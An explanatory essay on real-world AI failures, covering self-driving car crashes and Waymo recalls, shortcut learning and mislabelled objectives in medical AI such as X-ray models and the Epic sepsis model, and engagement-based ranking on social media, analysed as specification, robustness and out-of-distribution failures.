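Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that technical classes of problems, such as those proposed by Amodei and colleagues, miss the main causes of crashes like Uber's in Tempe. News reports concentrated on the software's failure to identify a pedestrian. But Uber was testing an unfinished product that people expected to fail, so Raji and Dobbe think it is more important to ask why the safeguards around it were inadequate.

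They make the same argument about a fatal crash in 2016 near Williston, Florida, in which Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden Autopilot but relied on it too much, which the NTSB named among the causes. In both cases, people had a working way to interrupt the system but did not use it in time.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash in Tempe was the operator's distraction. It traced three contributing factors to Uber's safety culture: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Raji and Dobbe overstate this finding when they call Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause.

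When one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager responsible solely for the risks of testing on public roads. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

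The assurance class, which covers people's ability to monitor, understand and stop a running system, accounts for much of this. A working brake pedal is not enough for assurance, because people are very bad at watching for failures in a machine that seldom fails, and research cited by the NTSB suggests they get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. A company that relies on human supervision therefore has to check how its supervisors behave after hours of uneventful driving.

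Assurance does not explain why a company lets its safeguards weaken. It covers the loss of the second operator but not the pressure to put more cars on the road. It also leaves out the role of the authorities. The NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as another contributing factor, since the state did not require companies to apply for approval before testing self-driving cars. Assurance also takes the designers' aims as given. The pedestrians on Uber's test route had no say in the experiment, and Raji and Dobbe want a wider range of people to help decide what counts as safe.

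The technical classes of failure are still useful. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions and allow for people crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the accident, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. This was an easy test because engineers had already studied the accident, but it shows that the specification failures affected the outcome.

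### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood then washed the car into a creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

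Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, all of which had the defect. A software fault can affect a whole fleet, whereas a human driver's bad judgement about water affects one car. A repair can also reach the whole fleet, and Waymo applied its interim remedy to every vehicle on the day of the incident.

In San Antonio, the car detected the water and slowed down, so its perception worked at least partly, although it may have misjudged the depth. The clearest failure was in the driving rule. A car that detects possibly impassable water should stop, but on faster roads Waymo's cars might only slow down. The limits on the conditions in which the car could drive also failed. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars after defect* reports that two flash-flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, yet the car was still allowed on the road.

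Waymo's interim remedy changed only the conditions in which its cars could drive. It used weather restrictions and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

Nine days later, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo relies partly on these alerts to decide where its cars can go, so its restrictions could not help when a road flooded before an alert. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, as it had already done in San Antonio.

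A stricter stopping rule would have risks too, because a car that stops in traffic for a false alarm can itself be a hazard. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin stalled at water on the road while human drivers in the next lane passed through easily, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today.

Slowing without stopping looks like a specification failure, but it was an out-of-distribution failure if the software learned this response from driving data that contained few deep floods. Waymo did not say whether the software had learned the response or engineers had written it as a rule, and it left the filing's space for the cause of the defect blank.

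The industry standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that remain when every part works as built. These can come from an *insufficiency of specification*, where the description of what the car should do is wrong or incomplete for some situation. They can also come from a *performance insufficiency*, where the technology is not good enough, such as a camera that cannot see far enough in the dark. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that turns such a weakness into a hazard. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

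At Tempe, the system's lack of a goal for people crossing outside a crosswalk was an insufficiency of specification, and its unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. "Specification" is broader here than in a comparison of R with R*, because it covers all the rules for a car's behaviour and not only the training objective. This broader meaning suits cars, which combine learned components with many rules written by engineers. However, the standard's category of performance insufficiency does not distinguish robustness failures from out-of-distribution failures, which often need different repairs.

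### School buses and closed lanes

American law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car waiting for a bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

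The rule had existed before without causing this behaviour, and it was sensible in most situations. The specification failure was that the software could prioritise clearing the way for a bus over waiting for it, and nobody noticed until a change elsewhere brought the two aims into conflict. Testing either part alone could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to this behaviour. It updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that they would no longer prioritise moving out of the way over staying stopped, and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

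Waymo cars continued to pass school buses. On 12 January 2026, a car in Austin stopped for one and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB found that the worker answered "No", and the car then drove past the extended stop arm. Human oversight made the outcome worse in this case, because the software had already stopped the car correctly. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further case in Austin on 25 March.

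In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the school-bus defect in 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Mistakes by remote workers or errors in other parts of the software could produce the same behaviour, so this does not show that the original fault remained. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

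Remote help can also arrive too late when the same problem affects hundreds of cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge in these requests caused delays.

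In April and May 2026, at least 13 Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and some of them drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to prioritising hazards wrongly, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Wrong prioritisation is a specification failure, while failing to recognise the zone is a robustness or out-of-distribution failure, depending on whether the training data included similar zones.

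In June, Waymo updated the software to improve recognition and priorities, and began returning its cars to freeways. But it recorded another eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company withdrew from freeways nationwide. It then recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, over the closed-lane incidents. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to.

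Waymo dealt with the closed lanes by restricting where its cars could drive, as it had after the San Antonio flood. This is sensible when engineers do not fully understand a failure, because it can help whether the fault lies in recognition or in the driving rules. However, it works only if the company can identify the dangerous conditions in advance, which is easy for freeways but was not for the flood in Atlanta.

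### The safety record

These cases show how self-driving cars fail, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous the cars are overall. Rivers notes that Waymo puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers. In an earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), researchers mostly from Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

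Small errors in the human benchmark are unlikely to explain a difference this large. Deaths are harder to compare, because there is about one death on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, and the study covered fewer miles than that. The average may also change when a company moves into new conditions, such as freeways or cities with frequent floods.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States, according to Education Week (2026). Austin's school district reported thousands of violations in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet, compared with at least 19 by Waymo cars. These totals do not show which group is safer, because there are far more human drivers. A fair comparison would need the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus.

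A self-driving car can have an excellent average record and still handle one rare situation worse than almost any human driver would. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile route where it happened about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. Human drivers typically drive more than 100 times that distance for each death, so those trips gave very little evidence about the risk of a fatal crash.

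## Misdiagnosis by medical AI

A wrong diagnosis by medical AI is harder to notice than a car crash, because a patient whose illness the software missed looks much like any other patient who got worse. Much of the evidence about these errors therefore comes from researchers who went looking for them. They test a model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, alter an image to see whether the model's answer changes, or compare its predictions with how ill the patients really are. Each method is good at revealing a different kind of failure.

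### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by the *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

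A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The first figure is less impressive than it looks. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's, so a program could do well just by knowing where an image came from. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that came from Mount Sinai, and b the share of the other images that came from NIH. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of:

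ab + ½ [ a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b ] = (a + b)/2

The first term covers the pairs the program ranks correctly, and the second covers pairs from the same place, which it can only rank at random. With a at about 0.91 and b at about 0.80, the formula gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program and measured an AUC of 0.861.

The trained network scored 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, where it could not use an image's source as a clue to the diagnosis. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana therefore reflects roughly what it could already do, and the figure of 0.931 was inflated.

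Another network was trained to identify the source of an image, and did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

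Zech and colleagues then tested whether networks use this information to predict pneumonia. They assembled training sets with the same number of patients from each place and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the places.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
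| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's source predicted the disease, the better the network did on images from familiar hospitals, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so it is less certain that the networks trained on uneven data got worse there. The gap between the two columns is much clearer. It is an out-of-distribution failure, caused by the kind of shortcut that makes a classifier detect grass instead of cows.

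Some of the other differences between hospitals may have come from the labels. Mount Sinai's labels counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the others used. The score of a network trained only on Mount Sinai's images fell from 0.802 there to 0.717 at NIH, and the difference in labeling standards may explain part of that drop.

### Swapped markers and COVID-19

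Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar training set from 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the region of Valencia, Spain.

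To find out which clues the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. Swapping the left and right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by a factor of about a million. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network used such clues but not how often the clues determined its answer.

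The drop in Spain might also have come from a difference in how the images were labelled. The published images probably showed obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those where a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, so the labels were unlikely to be the cause.

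Testing at a second hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. If many of the training images show this tube, a network may learn to detect it instead of the collapsed lung. It could then do well at every hospital but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Similarly, DeGrave and colleagues found that patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from the others in their data from both countries, so some of the performance that remained in Spain may also have come from shortcuts.

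Better data collection helps prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, a model's performance can still decline within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ran 11 months longer. Its AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.76 on the first set.

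### Ink marks and darker skin

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with ink before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested a commercial melanoma detector on pictures of 130 skin lesions with and without such marks. The detector correctly identified 84.1% of the harmless moles as harmless without ink, but only 45.8% of the same moles with ink. Cropping the ink out of the pictures removed the problem.

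Because this comparison used the same moles with and without ink, it identifies the cause more directly than a test at a new hospital could. Ink on healthy skin does not change the correct diagnosis, so the error resembles a robustness failure. But if the training images showed ink mostly around melanomas, the detector had learned a misleading rule, and its developers would need to add pictures of harmless moles with ink.

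In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested existing dermatology models on 656 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The models did worse on dark skin than on light skin. Further training on these images closed the gap, which suggests that the original training data included too few images of dark skin.

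However, dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye also did worse on dark skin, and developers often use such judgements as training labels. If a doctor labels a melanoma harmless, a model that reproduces the label perfectly will miss it too. More pictures of dark skin would help with the shortage of examples, but they would also need more accurate labels.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had properly tested it.

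*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred (67%). It also flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Staff would therefore have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

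Even this overstates how useful the alerts were, because doctors had already recognised many of the cases. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the discrepancy to how Epic labeled sepsis cases. Epic identified them from billing records, which are an unreliable guide to who had sepsis, and dated the onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that doctors noticed, at about the time they noticed them, while hospitals wanted warnings of sepsis that doctors had not yet noticed.

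This is a specification failure, and the model's inputs made it worse. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by repeating the doctor's suspicion. Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the 2021 study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

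The label is only part of the explanation. When the 2026 study tested the original model at four health systems using the same clinical definition of sepsis, the model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so differences between the hospitals must account for much of that range. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The low figure from 2021 therefore probably reflects both a specification failure and an out-of-distribution failure. Scoring the same patients against both definitions would show how much each contributed.

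Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed both problems. Developers trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past patients. In the 2026 study, which covered 227,091 hospital visits, the second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. Epic changed the label, the type of model and the local training together, so the study cannot show which change helped most.

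The new version still produces many false alarms, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. If a share p of patients develop sepsis, and the model flags a share s of those and correctly clears a share c of the rest, the probability that a flagged patient has sepsis is:

p × s / ( p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c) )

At Michigan, 4.1% of patients had sepsis. The model flagged 60% of them and cleared 83% of the patients without sepsis, so only 13% of the patients it flagged had the condition. To raise that share to half while still flagging 60% of sepsis cases, the model would have to clear 97.4% of patients without sepsis. Any imperfect test for a rare condition produces many false alarms, so a false alarm is not always a sign of a faulty objective or unfamiliar data. Over a 12-hour period, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

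The scores also aren't comparable between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, the same software needed an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model, four years after the study that exposed its weaknesses.

### Predicting cost instead of need

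Many American health systems use software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined widely used software that gave patients a risk score based on their predicted healthcare costs. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

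Unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on White patients. Two patients might each need $10,000 of treatment, but one gets all of it while the other has trouble seeing a doctor and gets $6,000 worth. A perfect predictor of cost would rank the second patient below the first, level with a healthier patient who needs and gets $6,000 of treatment.

More data of the same kind would not correct this error. As its data grow, a model trained to predict cost approaches E[C | x], the average cost C for patients with record x. It gets better at predicting spending but no better at recognising untreated needs. Testing the model at another hospital might not reveal the error, since its cost predictions could be accurate there too. The researchers found the error only when they compared the scores with the patients' health.

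The program used cost as its label for health. Cost is convenient because it is already in the records, and by some measures it predicts health fairly well. The people who chose it may never have considered race. If the program had treated equally sick patients alike, the share of Black patients who got extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The harm was a missed offer of care rather than a false diagnosis.

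The figures come from one program at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so they may not apply elsewhere. It adds that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that health systems apply tools of this general type to about 200 million Americans a year, so even a modest error in the choice of label can affect many people.

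### Simulated patients

The X-ray and sepsis models were each designed to detect particular conditions. Newer systems based on language models can consider almost any diagnosis and select follow-up questions. Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors that chooses questions and medical tests one step at a time, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

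*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes how Microsoft tested a diagnostic AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or a human doctor first sees a short summary of a case and then asks for more details. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it. The test measures the accuracy of the final diagnosis and the cost of visits and medical tests.

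MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, according to results published in *Science* in October 2026. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives 36% for doctors who could consult textbooks and the internet and 22% for those who could not. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The differences are large, and MAI-DxO did well even though it had to work out which information to request. But the doctors were generalists working alone, and in a real hospital, specialists or a team would usually handle cases this difficult. Their 36% is therefore a poor estimate of how often hospitals diagnose such cases correctly.

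The journal also deliberately selects unusual cases, so a system that does well on them may be too quick to suspect rare diseases in ordinary patients. For example, a symptom might be 20 times as likely with a rare disease as with a common one. If the two diseases are equally frequent among the test cases, a patient with the symptom has a 95% probability of having the rare disease. If the common disease is 1,000 times as frequent, as it might be in a clinic, the probability is about 2%. The emergency cases partly address this concern, but neither set shows how often the system would alarm healthy people.

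A gatekeeper working from a finished record is also easier to question than a patient, who may forget a symptom, leave out a medicine or describe chest pain as indigestion. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured the difference this can make. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using other sources of their choice.

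Participants often left out important details and did not always pick out the right suggestion from the model's reply. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, as MAI-DxO is designed to do. The study is still good evidence that a model's score on written cases can greatly overstate how much it helps the public.

The wording of a patient's message can also affect a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces, and uncertain or emotional language to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. The language models they tested became more likely to tell patients to manage at home. This is a robustness failure, and a gatekeeper that always writes clearly would not expose it.

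Microsoft's simulation also did not establish whether patients would recover faster or live longer, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Naming the right disease is a proxy for helping the patient, because a correct diagnosis may come too late to help or may follow a risky test that the patient did not need. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are now studying the system with real patients in emergency and hospital care.

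### Recalls of medical devices

Recalls give some idea of how often authorised products go wrong. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

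However, a recall count is a poor measure of misdiagnosis. Some recalls concern faults that harmed nobody, and many diagnostic errors never lead to a recall because nobody connects them with the software. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on sale. The studies of X-rays and sepsis suggest that such monitoring should compare results between hospitals and check them against what later happened to the patients. A company that counts only complaints will miss patients whom its software wrongly cleared, because those patients have no reason to suspect an error.

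## Recommender systems and chatbots tuned for engagement

Health systems ranked patients by predicted cost partly because cost was already in their records. Social media companies have an even more convenient measure, because their software logs every click, reply and second of viewing. Engineers call these signals *engagement*, and a *recommender system* uses them to choose what each person sees next.

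### How a feed turns behaviour into a score

A recommender system first gathers posts it could show a user. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts what the user will do. Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The system then combines its predictions into one number, typically a weighted sum:

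score = Σ wₖ × P(the user does k | post)

Here wₖ is the number of points the company assigns to behaviour k. The highest-scoring posts go to the top of the feed, and the user's response to them becomes training data for later predictions.

This score is the written objective R. It uses engagement as a sign that the user wants more of the same, which is often true. But 40 seconds of viewing adds the same amount whether the viewer was delighted or horrified, and a furious reply can add as much as a friendly one.

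The choice of weights matters a great deal, as Facebook found after changing them in 2018. The company said it wanted to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and relatives, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the new weights from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30.

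Suppose a ranking system gives a like a weight of 1 and a substantial comment a weight of 30. A holiday photograph with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a substantial comment scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A political provocation with a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a substantial comment scores 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3, so it ranks above the photograph. If only likes counted, the photograph would rank first.

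Facebook's own researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage, and that publishers and political parties were adapting their posts to it, which is an example of adversarial Goodhart. The warnings are good evidence of what the company knew, but weaker evidence of how much the change contributed to public anger, since many countries were politically divided before the new weights were introduced.

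### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension hid the Twitter page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

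The table gives the main differences between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
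| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. Readers' overall preference for the ranked tweets was much smaller, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Yet in Twitter's internal experiments, the ranked feed had made people spend more time on the site.

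The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and their significant results remained significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. GPT-4's ratings broadly agreed with those of the participants. Comparing two feeds for the same person partly separates the effect of ranking from the person's choice of accounts. This matters because earlier studies of YouTube had found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, not through recommendations.

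The separation is incomplete, though, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated twenty tweets one by one, whereas people using Twitter normally scroll past most tweets.

The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, ranked by what each participant said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. It showed readers less hostility towards their own side and about as much towards the other side. Its effect on readers' opinions of either side did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's feed.

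People's stated preferences are therefore another proxy with its own faults. When the researchers broke ties between equally welcome tweets by favouring the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rearrange, half of them already selected for engagement, so a company with millions of posts might get better or worse results.

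### Polarisation and wellbeing

Showing people angrier posts does not necessarily change their views for long. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

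A chronological feed changes many things at once, and this one also showed users more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days. Users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer such posts, and cooled by about the same amount when they saw more.

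The two results are compatible, because removing a particular kind of post can have a small effect even if replacing the whole ranking has no detectable effect. Neither experiment measures what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. Milli and colleagues point out that users might then write different posts, which would change the chronological feed too.

Evidence on wellbeing is also mixed. In the Twitter audit, the ranked feed made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious but also happier. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, and reported that emotional state improved by an average of about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. These effects are small, and they come from leaving a platform altogether, so they do not isolate the effect of ranking. A small average effect could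 still hide serious harm to a minority of users.

### Recommendations that change the user

Developers often test a new ranking algorithm on records of what users did in the past. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why this can fail. If ω is the algorithm, L its loss on a piece of data x, and T the fixed test data, the test measures

M(ω) = E₍ₓ∼T₎ [ −L(x, ω) ]

but the performance after deployment is

G(ω) = E₍ₓ∼D(ω)₎ [ −L(x, ω) ]

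D(ω) is the distribution of data after the algorithm has influenced its users. Old records don't reflect this influence. The system itself causes this distribution shift, much as the agent in Monster Gridworld created an unfamiliar situation by destroying all the monsters.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the problem with a simulated user. Each item the system recommends is a number x, and the user's original taste is θ = 0.2. After t items, the user's current taste is:

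θₜ = (αθ + x₁ + … + xₜ) / (α + t)

The original taste counts as much as α items, so recommendations change a user's taste more easily when α is small. After ten items with a value of 0, the taste is 0.167 for a user with α = 50 and 0.067 for a user with α = 5.

After each item, the user says whether it should have been higher or lower, and the system moves the next item by ω/t in that direction. Candidate algorithms differ only in ω. Their score over 100 items is the sum of

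1 / ( 0.00001 + (θₜ − xₜ)² )

which is large when items closely match the user's current taste. The developers' test assumes that α is 50, but for the real user it is 5.

Across 100,000 candidates, the test score and the real score had a correlation of 0.8. But the candidate with the highest test score, which had ω = 0.19, scored 61,099 on the test and only 986 with the real user. Another candidate, with ω = 0.31, scored 56,539 with the real user, so choosing the candidate with the highest test score gave less than 2% of the achievable real score.

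The scoring formula accounts for much of the size of this collapse. A perfect match on a single item earns 100,000 points, while a miss of 0.1 earns about 100, so a few near-perfect matches can decide the total. The formula makes huge errors in the test fairly likely, and strict selection does the most damage when such errors are likely.

The real score G is also limited because it compares items with the user's current taste instead of the original one. A system that changed what the user wanted and then supplied it would score perfectly. Someone worried about addiction would also want to measure the distance from θ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that the example is not compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that a high correlation in testing offers little protection when developers misjudge how users will respond.

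Companies also run A/B tests, which give a new version to some real users and compare them with the rest. A test captures users' reactions, but only while it runs. If the company measures how often people return, it will also count a compulsive habit as a success.

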